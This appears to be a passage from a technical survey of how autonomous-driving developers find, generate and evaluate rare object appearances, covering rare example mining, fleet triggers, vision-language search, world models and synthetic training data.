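Jiang and colleagues cite pedestrians in Halloween costumes as one reason for their work, but their main experiments cover only vehicles and use length as a proxy for rarity. Many vehicles longer than 7 metres are ordinary buses and lorries, which are uncommon in the data but easy for an analyst to name.

For such a form, a simpler method works about as well. Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes gave a precision of 0.498 on long vehicles, slightly higher than using the flow with the same automatic labels. Precision on all vehicles was lower, at 0.865 compared with 0.882. A flow should be most useful for forms nobody has thought to search for, and a test based on length cannot measure that.

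The objects that the flow scored as rarest included truck loading ramps, protruding ducts, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Several of these would fit in a catalogue of unusual vehicles. Some of the other top results were labelling mistakes, which is one reason to have a person check the results before anyone spends time on a track.

Unusual surroundings can also raise a vehicle's rarity score. The flow model assigned lower densities to vehicles recorded in Kirkland, Washington, where the weather was mostly rainy, than to those in the main dataset. An ordinary car recorded in the rain might therefore be chosen for labelling instead of an unusual one.

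A supplement to the paper does test pedestrians. The team labelled 10% of the scenes and another 10% of the remaining tracks, then measured precision on the 5% of pedestrians that the flow scored as rarest. Precision was 0.060 with mined tracks and 0.038 with random ones, but the test is partly circular because a flow both chose the training examples and defined which test examples were rare. The supplement does not report how many of these pedestrians wore costumes or carried large objects. Even with human labels for every scene, the detector reached only 0.111, so many of these pedestrians may have been hard to detect rather than rare.

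### Asking the fleet for stop signs

An archive contains only what a developer's cars have saved. Tesla used its customers' cars to look for new examples on the road, a method called a *fleet trigger*. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described it in a 2020 conference talk about stop signs. According to Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer-vision software, the talk covered signs that were partly hidden, mounted in unusual ways, or active only under certain conditions. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* also mentions signs that construction workers wave or that hang off school buses.

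Tesla's engineers noticed that the detection boxes around stop signs behind leaves flickered, because the software found the sign in one picture and lost it in the next. They used the examples they already had to train a small model to recognise partly hidden stop signs, and sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar pictures. They then used the new pictures to improve the main detector.

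CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) reports about 10,000 images in the collection, while *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports tens of thousands. Either way, Tesla gained far more examples of one narrow form than most public datasets contain. codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* connects this approach to a Tesla patent by Karpathy on obtaining training data.

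The method works only for forms that someone has already noticed and that have enough examples to train the first small model. A stop sign behind leaves met both conditions, because the flicker drew attention to it and Tesla's data already contained examples. A person in a banana costume might have gone unnoticed and might appear too rarely in the data to train the model.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a form appears in one of every million pictures, and the trigger catches 90% of these but also fires on 1 in 1,000 of the others. A million pictures would then yield about one real example and 1,000 false ones. People can sort through a thousand flagged pictures to find one example, but a team that wants 1,000 examples would have to sort through more than a million. A trigger for a very rare form therefore has to be highly selective, which is difficult when there are only a few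 examples to train it on.

### Searching with words

With a vision-language model, developers don't need to train a trigger for each form. The model converts pictures and text into vectors that can be compared, so a picture of a person on crutches has a vector close to that of the phrase "pedestrian with crutches". Developers can compute the picture vectors once and store them. To search for something new, the software converts its description into a vector and ranks the pictures by how close their vectors are to it.

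SearchAD measures how well searches find rare objects. Its annotators spent eight months inspecting every image, so the researchers could count the relevant images that a search missed. They tested eight models on all 90 categories, and the best, NARADIO, reached a *mean average precision* of 14.27%. A search that ranked every relevant image above every irrelevant one would score 100%.

A second measure is the share of relevant images among the first N results, where N is the number of relevant images in the category. NARADIO averaged 17.9%, or about nine of the first 50 results for a category with 50 relevant images. A random choice of 50 images from the roughly 79,000 in the test set would usually include none. Text search is thus a poor way to find every example, but it can work well for finding some, which may be enough for a team that wants training images.

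NARADIO's average precision varied widely by category, at 17.2% for vehicles, 9.7% for people and 4.1% for signs. Part of the reason is that most rare objects occupy a small part of the image. Many of the models tested compare a description with a single summary of the whole image, which may capture little about a distant person on crutches. NARADIO instead compares the description with each of 4,096 small areas, and it accepts larger images than most of the other models.

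Embacher and colleagues also found that some searches returned related but incorrect results. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, and a search for cars with an open bonnet returned cars with an open boot and open doors. The second error is especially relevant to finding rare appearances, because the object class was correct and only the unusual detail was wrong. A search for pedestrians in costumes could likewise return many pedestrians in ordinary coats.

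Searching with example pictures was less successful than searching with words. The best model reached 8.3% with five pictures per category. Training one of the weaker models further on SearchAD's labels raised its text search score from 9.1% to 12.1%. These tests did not include the newest and largest vision-language models, which might handle such descriptions better.

Developers can also use language models to find unusual scenes without first naming a form. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), researchers had a language model extract the things mentioned in written descriptions of driving scenes. They scored each thing by *inverse document frequency*, a standard measure from text search that rises as fewer descriptions mention it:

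rarity = log(number of descriptions / number that mention the thing)

If 10 of 100,000 descriptions mention stilts, the score is about 9.2 using natural logarithms, compared with 0.7 for cars if half the descriptions mention them. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and chose 1,000. The ranking could bring up a pedestrian on stilts even if nobody had searched for the word, but only if the description mentioned the stilts and not just a pedestrian.

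*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses a vision-language model to pick out camera scenes that contain rare kinds of object. A 3D detector then trains on the annotations for those scenes. This helps because a lidar point cloud may have too little detail to reveal that an object is unusual, while the camera image shows it clearly.

### Starting from a failure

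*Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, describes a tool called Meteor that automatically looks for the causes of a driving system's errors. Given an error, Meteor proposes a cause, then uses text searches to find similar scenes and test whether the system has a consistent weakness. If it does, Meteor selects scenes for further training, and a companion tool, Genario, generates artificial variations of them.

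In Mobileye's example, the system had failed to detect hazards on the road. Meteor produced a possible explanation, that the system gave too little weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles that blended into the surface, and then searched for similar scenes. The same process could in principle start with a missed pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, produce the explanation that bright clothing caused the miss, and search for other people in yellow. If the detector found most of those people, the explanation would probably be wrong, and the team could look for another before spending money on labels.

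Testing the explanation is the most promising part of this design. With enough recordings, a developer could narrow down why the detector missed some people by comparing those in yellow by day, those in yellow at night and those in other bright colours.

Mobileye is describing its own product and gives no measured results, such as how many of Meteor's explanations were correct, how many weaknesses the tool found or how much the retrained system improved. Mobileye also does not explain how Meteor recognises a failure when no human label shows what the system should have detected.

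Mobileye looks for failures that recur, and does not try to train against combinations of conditions so rare that they are practically unrepeatable. This makes sense for training, since a single recording gives Meteor little evidence for testing an explanation. But in Koopman's scenario of 100,000 rare surprises, few types would recur, so Meteor could help only if it found a weakness that many of them shared.

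### How Waymo selected its long-tail scenes

WOD-E2E is an example of what such searches select. Waymo released it as a camera-based benchmark for end-to-end driving models. It has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, with the test answers hidden.

Waymo chose the scenes mainly with rules that run on automatic labels, such as the positions, tracks and predicted movements of other road users. Xu and colleagues applied the rules to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, which left 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, which does not fit these figures and is probably an error.

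The scenes fall into eleven categories, and few of the rules concern odd forms. The pedestrian rules cover poor visibility, unexpected behaviour and dangerous movements, so a person in a dinosaur costume who crosses normally in good light meets none of them. "Special vehicles" means emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. "Foreign object debris" includes animals and large boxes, which mostly belong to novel classes. The "construction" rules cover people in uniform directing traffic, who might hold a stop sign, but they are included because of what they are doing.

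The "Spotlight" category comes closest. Waymo's researchers used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to search the recordings for particular unusual objects, and they chose challenging scenes by hand. They do not list the objects, so it is unclear how many were unusual pedestrians, vehicles or signs. Someone also had to decide what to search for, so the category shares the main weakness of text search.

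### What driving models score

The benchmark measures whether a model plans a sensible path for the next five seconds. For each scene, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking into account safety, traffic law, reaction time, unnecessary braking and progress. A model whose path stays close enough to a rated one gets that path's score. Further away, the score falls quickly:

score = raters' score × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

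Here *d* is the model's distance from the rated path, divided by the allowed distance. At speeds of 40 km/h or more, the allowed sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. If the model is 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 10, *d* is 1.2 and the score is about 6.3. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and sets a minimum score of 4. The final score is the average across the eleven categories.

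The best published score on the hidden test is 8.135, from Seo and Joa (2026) in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They added a controller to an existing model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. The controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path. The ten best earlier methods they list scored between 7.84 and 8.079, so the leading scores are close.

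These scores are also close to that of the recorded driving. *Poutine* (2025), which describes the model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, reports that the path the recorded car actually took scored only 8.13 on the validation scenes, while an early version of the model scored 8.12. That version scored 7.91 on the hidden test, so the test scenes may be somewhat harder and the recorded driving might score below 8.13 there too. A model that matches the recorded car's score does not necessarily drive as well, because it only had to plan one five-second path per scene.

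*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models that have both overall and Spotlight scores. All ten scored lower on Spotlight (6.41 to 7.25) than overall (7.54 to 8.08). The larger of two DriveMA models scored slightly higher overall than the smaller one but lower on Spotlight, 7.17 compared with 7.25. This is consistent with unusual objects causing trouble even for the best models. However, Waymo chose the Spotlight scenes because they were challenging, so heavy traffic, poor visibility or difficult manoeuvres could also explain the gap.

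A path score is also weak evidence of whether a model recognised what it saw. A model could mistake a person in a costume for a bush and still get full marks for steering around it, or recognise the person and lose points for braking too hard. Because scores can't go below 4, a path towards a pedestrian may get the same score as one that merely takes the wrong turning.

The score appears to reflect driving quality better than distance from the recorded path does. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* describes a test in a simulator where other road users could react to the car. The path that raters scored highest was also the best by the simulator's measures of collisions, progress and similar outcomes in 82% of cases, compared with 51% when paths were ranked by distance. A team could use the same scoring for rare appearances by building a category of scenes with costumed pedestrians, overturned trucks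 and hand-held signs, and pairing them with ordinary versions of the same scenes.

### Forms that get no score

Rare Example Mining calculates a rarity score only for objects that the detector has found. If the detector misses a costumed pedestrian in every picture, it produces no box or feature vector for that pedestrian, so there is nothing to send to a labeller. Jiang and colleagues could score missed objects in part of their evaluation because they had human-drawn boxes for them, and they found that the detector missed more objects as rarity increased. In an archive without such boxes, the rarest objects are therefore the most likely to go unscored.

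Five detectors help if at least one finds the object, because the others' misses increase the disagreement. But all five have the same design and training data, so they will probably miss many of the same forms. Tesla's use of flickering boxes has a similar limit, because a sign that the software never finds has no box to flicker. Waymo's rules for WOD-E2E also depend on automatic labels, so a rule about pedestrians cannot select a person whom the labelling software missed.

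A rare form can also go unnoticed because the detector confuses it with a common one. Suppose the network computes nearly identical features for a person in a yellow raincoat and an ordinary yellow sign. The flow would place the person in a crowded region and give them a low rarity score, and all five detectors might confidently agree on "sign". Compressing the features to ten numbers may make this worse, because it keeps the directions in which objects vary most and can discard a detail that only a few objects have.

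Text search doesn't depend on the car's detector, so a search for people in yellow raincoats could find a person the detector labelled as a sign. A developer could also use a vision-language model to look for people in general, compare the results with the detector's boxes, and check by hand the places where only the vision-language model detects a person. This works best if the two models were trained on different data, and it still misses anyone both models fail to detect.

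Embacher and colleagues warn that datasets built by automatic pre-selection may leave out difficult objects. A detector can do well on such a dataset partly because the selection software missed the same objects the detector would have missed. People would have to search the discarded pictures to put those objects back.

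## Can generated scenes replace rare recordings?

No search can find an appearance that the fleet never recorded or that the selection software discarded. A developer who needs a pedestrian in a banana costume can instead generate a scene that contains one. The developer decides what to put in the scene and where, so the label comes with it and no detector has to find the pedestrian first. Developers use such scenes to train and test detectors.

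### Three ways to make a rare form

The oldest way to generate a scene is to build a 3D model of the object and place it in a simulated street. Software then calculates the image a camera would record, as in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues with school buses and fire engines. The developer knows the object's exact position and outline and can reuse the model in any pose. But someone has to build a model of every costume, and the images may look artificial.

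A developer can also edit an object with a rare appearance into a real recording. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) uses a similar method to replace common objects with objects of rarer classes. One generative model erases the common object, another inserts the rarer one, and a language model rejects poor results. The rest of the street stays real. Video is harder to edit than single images, because the inserted object has to keep its shape from frame to frame and match across all the cameras.

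The third way is to generate the whole scene from a written prompt with a *world model*, a generative model that produces driving scenes that respond to the vehicle's actions. Nobody has to build a 3D model of the costume or film it, but none of the scene is a recording of a real street.

Developers can combine these methods. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced a bus in a real front-camera picture with a truck carrying trees, then had their world model generate the other camera views and the following seconds.

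### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026) presented its own world model, based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo started from Genie 3 because a model trained only on a fleet's recordings learns only from what the fleet has encountered. General video probably contains far more people in costumes than driving data does.

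Engineers control the model in three ways. A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a new scene. A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Driving actions determine where the car goes, so engineers can ask what would have happened if the car had not yielded. The model can also convert a dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

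Waymo trained Genie 3 further so that it produces lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors, in addition to camera images. Waymo does not explain this training in any detail in its announcement.

The published examples include a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, a vehicle with furniture piled precariously on its roof, and a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road. The pedestrian is a clear case of a known class with a rare appearance. The vehicle with furniture is a better example than the truck, because the truck's front looks much like that of any oncoming truck and the unusual thing is its position.

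Waymo demonstrated the generated scenes with videos and two interactive lidar scenes, one of an elephant and one of a city street, but published no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data. It also does not say whether its detector labelled the T-rex as a pedestrian. The videos show that an engineer can generate such a scene on request, which is already useful for an appearance that might take years to record.

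### Driving inside OmniDreams

In a *closed-loop* test, the driving system's actions change what its sensors receive next. A plain recording can't be used for this because its images no longer match the tested car's position if that car brakes earlier than the recorded one did. Some simulators avoid this problem by reconstructing the recorded street in 3D, but their images get worse as the car moves away from the original route.

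*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model built for such tests and trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The driving system chooses a path, and a simulator called AlpaSim passes it to the OmniDreams server. The server draws a simplified view of the scene, with lane lines and a box for each road user. The world model uses this view, a text prompt and its own recent frames to generate the next camera images, which go back to the driving system. The model generates no lidar data. In the main experiment, the driving system could choose a new path only every 533 milliseconds, which is a drawback for testing reactions to someone who steps out suddenly, because a car at 40 mph covers nearly 10 metres in that time.

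NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each in both OmniDreams and its reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec. The systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by total collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

That conclusion is too strong. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so almost any reasonable simulator would probably have ranked them correctly. The fourth was built from OmniDreams. The reference was another simulator, and NVIDIA counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. The test therefore provides little evidence about unusual forms.

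NVIDIA also found that far from the recorded path, OmniDreams' images kept their quality much better than NuRec's. But they became less like real video as a scene went on. On a standard measure of this difference, where lower is better, the best version of OmniDreams scored 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second scene and 268.4 in the last five.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes generating videos of unusual objects by pasting them into the first frame. The videos often developed distortions because the simplified view had no box for the pasted object. The engineers then trained another version of the model with some boxes randomly removed, which taught it to keep an object moving plausibly without a box. The published examples look coherent, but NVIDIA gives no success rate and no results for how driving systems responded.

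### Searching generated images for weak groups

Generated images can also help a team discover which forms a model gets wrong. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, developed a method for this at Bosch and tested it on general image classifiers. Their main example is the minivan:

1. Describe the domain by attributes. They used viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.
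2. Select some of the combinations. They chose 1,230, enough to include every possible triple of values.
3. Write each combination into a prompt and generate 16 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.
4. Run the classifier on the images and rank the combinations by how badly it does.

The score for each combination is:

weakness ≈ median of (1 − classifier's score for "minivan") over the 16 images

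The median keeps a few badly drawn images from deciding the result.

The search found the earlier example of a very narrow weak group: small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of these images "snowplow", and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 of 1,000 images. Changing only the colour, the size or the background did not cause the error in ViT-B/16, but changing all three together did. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the plough. This is another shortcut, like "yellow means sign". Because the error depends on at least three attributes, tests with only pairwise coverage could easily have missed it.

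Rare combinations appear more often when the prompts name them. In a simpler trial with 100 combinations of car type, colour and background, the plain prompt "An image of a car" produced the rarest combination in fewer than 1 in 10,000 images. When the prompts named the combinations, each one made up at least 1 in 200 images. Another model classified about 89% of the images as showing the requested combination.

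To check the search, the team planted known weaknesses in a simple classifier. With 16 or more images per combination, the search ranked the planted weakness at or near the top. It can still count the generator's mistakes as classifier errors. If Stable Diffusion draws a snowplough when the prompt asks for a minivan, "snowplow" is the right answer. Such mistakes probably do not explain the errors on orange minivans, because a third classifier, ConvNeXt-B, labelled only 1% of the same images "snowplow".

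These classifiers label one prominent object without having to locate it in traffic. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) applies a related approach to automated vehicles' perception systems, using a guided image generator to search for rare failures under varied environmental conditions.

### Does training on synthetic forms help with real ones?

Cheng and colleagues generated scenes of trucks carrying large trees. From behind, branches hide almost the whole body of such a truck, so it looks very different from an ordinary vehicle. Their archive of hundreds of thousands of hours contained fewer than five clips of these trucks. They adapted their world model to those clips, generated 500 ten-second clips, and added them to 50,000 real clips to train a detector.

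Training with the synthetic clips increased the number of tree trucks the detector found in the real test data from 1 to 69, out of 99 labelled. Its average precision on the regular test set was almost unchanged, at 66.7% before and 66.8% after.

The jump is too large to be noise, but it may overstate how well the detector would handle a new tree truck. The 99 labels mark boxes in individual frames, so a single truck recorded for ten seconds at ten frames per second could account for all of them. Cheng and colleagues do not say how many different trucks appear in the test, or whether any of them also appear in the clips used to adapt the generator. They also did not compare their method with repeating the few real clips during training, which would have shown how much the generated scenes added.

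Other experiments found smaller gains or tested something less relevant to rare appearances. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 40,000 synthetic A-frame signs and 20,000 warning tripods to a driving dataset, which raised average precision on rare categories by 3.5%. *LTDA-Drive* reports a 34.75% improvement on rare classes over comparable methods, but those classes are ordinary pedestrians and cyclists, which are scarce in the dataset it used. The earlier WheelPose experiment with computer-generated wheelchair users is more relevant to rare appearances, since the retrained model detected real people it had previously missed.

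In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed less of the recording. They started with real front-camera videos of rare events and generated only the missing side views, to train a driving model that needs several cameras. They then tested the model on 53 rare events in AlpaSim, where higher scores are better.

| Extra training data | All events | Uncommon vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.575 |
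| Random recordings | 0.716 | 0.733 |
| Rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.758 |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.717 |
| The same, plus Waymo recordings with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.765 |

Overall, generated side views were nearly as good as real ones, but most of the improvement over the original model also occurred with random recordings. For uncommon vehicles, the category closest to rare appearances, the first set of generated views did slightly worse than random recordings, and the score rose only when Liu and colleagues added the Waymo material. With so few events, these small differences could be due to chance. The test took place in a simulator, so it does not show an improvement on the road.

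In every experiment except WheelPose, the synthetic material supplemented much more real driving data or, in *OpenLongTail*, filled in part of a real recording. The experiments support adding synthetic examples of a form that is nearly absent from a dataset, but none shows that a developer could do without real recordings. The tree truck experiment still needed a few real clips to start.

### Does failure in a generated scene predict failure on the road?

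Waabi, a self-driving company that builds its own simulator, considers a simulator realistic if the driving system behaves in it much as it would in the same situation on a real road, regardless of how the images look to a person. By this standard, a crude video of a T-rex could be a better test than a beautiful one.

The most direct check of generated scenes against real ones is *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that describe a car's cabin, including whether the driver wears a seat belt or a child seat faces backwards. The researchers rendered scenes from modelled objects, then recreated 53 of them in a real vehicle with volunteers, luggage and a baby doll, which took up to six hours. A BMW prototype analysed both versions, and its results for the two agreed on 89% of the features compared.

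That figure is high partly because it includes every feature that the prototype got right in both images. If the prototype were right about 90% of the features in each version and its errors were unrelated, the results would still agree 82% of the time. A more useful figure would be the share of failures in rendered scenes that recurred in the real car. The method would transfer well to rare appearances. A team could take the generated costumes that a detector misses, dress volunteers in similar ones and film them on a closed track.

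In a smaller check, Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs that matched the orange minivan in the snow, and the classifiers labelled six to eight of them "snowplow". The weakness discovered with generated images was therefore real. But ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on six of the 16 photographs, compared with only 1% of the generated images. Even with so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on real photographs is about 15% to 65%.

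So a failure on generated images can be worth investigating, but a pass may be very weak evidence that a model handles real ones. A team that relied on the generated minivans would have made a serious mistake by passing ConvNeXt-B.

A model can also reach similar outputs in different ways. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) examined 2,880 cases in which a model for steering, drivable areas or lane lines processed a generated image. In 426 cases (15%), the image and the model's output seemed faithful, but the model reached the output in a noticeably different way. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, because the paper ranks cases against one another. Still, these cases are a reason to doubt that a match on one image will hold for the next.

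Companies have made broader claims. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies show that test results in GAIA-3, a world model from the British company Wayve, closely match those from real driving. EVMagz describes these as early internal tests, and neither outlet gives a figure for the match. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge world models for safety-critical use. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey, says there is still no standard way to measure how well such models cover rare cases, and warns that better results on synthetic scenes may not reduce risk on real roads.

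### The generator's own long tail

A generator is also trained on data in which some forms are rare, so it may draw them badly. Cheng and colleagues found that their model did not draw rare objects reliably when trained only on general driving data. Across objects in general, a vision-language model classified 59.1% of the generated ones as matching their written descriptions, compared with 75.4% of those in real video. Sorokin and colleagues tried several generative image editors to make their rendered cabins look more realistic, but the editors sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera.

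A generator's most dangerous mistake would be to make a rare appearance look too ordinary. If it tends to draw costumed people with visible faces and normal legs, a detector could pass thousands of tests on generated scenes and still miss someone in a full inflatable suit.

Generators have an advantage over detectors because they can learn from general video and pictures, where costumes are much more common than on the road. The tree truck example suggests that a handful of driving clips may be enough to fill a specific gap. People can also inspect the generated scenes and reject a costume that looks wrong, but this works less well for lidar and other sensor data that is hard to judge by eye.

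### Laser returns from a costume

Real lidar returns depend on an object's shape and on how its surface reflects the laser. Thin shiny nylon, thick fur and cardboard may produce different patterns. A world model that learned how camera images and lidar relate from ordinary pedestrians has to extrapolate to a person in a dinosaur suit, and the returns it generates can look realistic but be inaccurate.

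Cheng and colleagues found one such error in their own model. A standard technique for making a generator follow its instructions more closely oversaturated the colours in the camera images and systematically shifted the distances in the lidar data. The shifted distances were unacceptable for a driving simulator, so they switched to another technique. They could detect the error because it affected ordinary scenes, for which they had real data. An error that affected only costumes would be much harder to notice.

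Modelled objects avoid part of the problem, because software can calculate the distance to each point on a known shape, though someone still has to specify how the fabric reflects. Training can also compensate for some differences between synthetic and real lidar. In *RareBoost3D*, Lin, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to represent synthetic and real objects of the same class in similar ways, and its results on real lidar data improved significantly. But this corrects for general differences and would not reveal errors in the returns from one particular costume. To find those errors, a developer could scan a few real costumes and compare the scans with the generated versions, which would cost much less than recording the costumes in traffic.

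### Who writes the prompt?

A world model produces a T-rex only if someone prompts it to. Guidewords can supply prompts, and combining attributes can multiply them. Generating an image costs so little that a team can also test combinations nobody would bother to film. Metzen and colleagues searched among 1,230 candidates and found one that an engineer probably would not have prioritized, a small orange minivan in a snowy forest.

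People had still chosen the five attributes and their values. The search could not have found a weakness related to roof loads, because no attribute described them. Some forms are also hard to put into words, such as four people under a canoe, where the combined outline matters more than the parts.

A vaguer prompt does not solve this. If a team requested "a person in a costume" 10,000 times, the generator would probably produce plenty of popular costumes and hardly any that are rare in its training data, judging by the results of the plain request for a car.

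## What helps when a form was on nobody's list?

A car may still avoid a person in a costume that nobody thought to write a prompt for. The car's model may have learned about costumes from pictures unrelated to driving. Its sensors may detect something solid in the way without identifying it. If the car can't identify what is ahead, it can also slow down, stop or request help from a person.

### Knowledge from outside driving data

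A vision-language model trained on web images and text may recognise forms that a fleet has never recorded. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, tested ten such models with CODA-LM, a set of questions about 9,768 scenes from an enlarged version of CODA. In one task, a red rectangle marked an object, and the model had to describe it and explain how it might affect the car. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference that people had checked, and people then corrected its scores. These are some of the results, out of 100:

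| Model | All marked objects | Vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 51.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4V | 56.3 | 60.9 | 40.6 | 49.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 59.4 |
| CODA-VLM | 77.7 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

The first three are general models from 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues made CODA-VLM by training an open model on the rest of the CODA-LM scenes, which took three hours on eight processors. A general model can therefore improve quickly on odd road objects once it has examples, but this result is weak evidence of improvement on forms that are also missing from the examples.

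The red rectangle also made the task easier, because the models did not have to find the object. When GPT-4V described whole scenes from a plain prompt, it tended to concentrate on prominent objects and leave out minor obstacles. Like the earlier CODA results, the scores include many objects of novel classes.

Newer models still miss many objects. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* tested whether models could name the noteworthy objects in 1,000 selected rare scenes without hints. A clear mention of an object scored 1, a vague mention 0.5 and no mention 0. The best of ten general models, InternVL3-8B, averaged 55.2%. Models also describe things that are not there. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), which uses pictures of Indian roads, reports such errors in 50.8% to 61.6% of object descriptions. Czarnecki considers recognising and interpreting rare hazards one of the central challenges for vision-language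 models in vehicles, partly because the cues can be subtle.

These scores don't measure how long a model takes to answer. A model that needed two seconds could help the car plan a route around an overturned truck 200 metres ahead, but it would be too slow to help the car avoid someone stepping off the kerb.

An *open-vocabulary detector* uses similar knowledge to draw boxes around whatever matches a written class name. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tested one called Grounding DINO without training it for the task. Its average precision was 48.3% on RoadObstacle, which shows small objects lying on roads, and 19.5% on RoadAnomaly, a collection of web pictures that includes flocks of sheep.

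The results depend on the wording of the prompt, and people cannot write a prompt for an object they did not anticipate. This matters less for rare appearances of known classes, because "person" is the right prompt whatever someone is wearing. The detector still has to recognize someone in an inflatable dinosaur suit as a person, and these tests, which focus on novel classes, do not show how often it would.

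### What driving training can erase

Developers usually train a general model further on driving data before using it in a car, and this can damage the knowledge they chose it for. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* measures the loss as a ratio:

knowledge retained = object score after driving training / object score before it

Published driving models retained between 30% and 74% of the scores of the models they were built from. The best of them, an eight-billion-parameter version of ReCogDrive, scored 41.3%, compared with 55.2% for its original model, InternVL3-8B. In one example, it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had mentioned, and planned an unsafe path.

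Some of this loss may come from a change in what the models mention. A model trained to give short answers about traffic might leave out a rock that it could still identify if asked. The test cannot distinguish this from a failure to recognize the rock, but an unmentioned rock is worrying either way if the system plans from its own descriptions.

Training only a small add-on to the model is a common way to limit such damage, but one three-billion-parameter model trained this way retained only 65% of its original score. The researchers then left the original model unchanged and added learned prompts and several small modules for different driving situations. With this method, the same model retained 79%, and its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 41.0.

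### Recognising a pedestrian and driving on

Even a model that recognises an unusual pedestrian may not brake. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that plan a path directly from camera images. Four were *vision-language-action models*, which are vision-language models extended to produce driving paths, and two were built from video generators. The researchers pasted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes, at a point the car would reach in half a second to two seconds. Each edited scene differed from the original only in the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path came from the object.

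For four of the six models, a visible pedestrian raised the share of safe paths by at most about two percentage points. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but its path was still unsafe in 62% of scenes.

The two Alpamayo models generate reasoning text before planning a path. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path often did not slow enough. With the stationary car, the text itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, apparently because they treat a vehicle ahead as moving by default. An overturned truck could cause the same mistake.

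Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found information about the hazard inside such models, but the planned speed depended mostly on the car's recent speed and only weakly on how close the hazard was. Without retraining Alpamayo 1.5, they added a term to the process that generates its path, so that a hazard ahead influenced the path more.

Theodoridis and colleagues retrained the planning part of ReCogDrive instead. They kept the route from each recording and changed only the speed, using a constant deceleration:

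*a* = min(*v*² / 2*s*, 8 m/s²)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *s* is the distance to a point one metre before the object. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, 10 metres from an object, *a* is about 3.9 m/s², which is firm braking. They also pasted the same objects beside the car's path so the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked pasted.

Before training, seeing the objects raised the share of safe paths by 0.5 percentage points. After 276 training steps, it raised the share by 41.4 points. The training included no animals, yet the gain from seeing animals in the road grew from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In unedited pictures of stopped vehicles, where the researchers changed only the speed reported to the model, the share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The model's score for ordinary driving barely changed.

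The result for animals is the most encouraging one here for forms that nobody listed, because the model braked for animals even though its new training had left them out. But all the objects were easy to recognise. A standard detector found 99.3% of those pasted into the front-camera pictures, and it might do much worse on a person in a banana costume. Each test also used a single planned path, whereas a real car replans many times a second and might brake later.

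### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Lidar can show that something is in the road without any class label. A laser pulse that returns early has hit something. Software can divide the space around the car into small cells and keep a probability that each is occupied. A common update rule adds up the evidence from successive measurements:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

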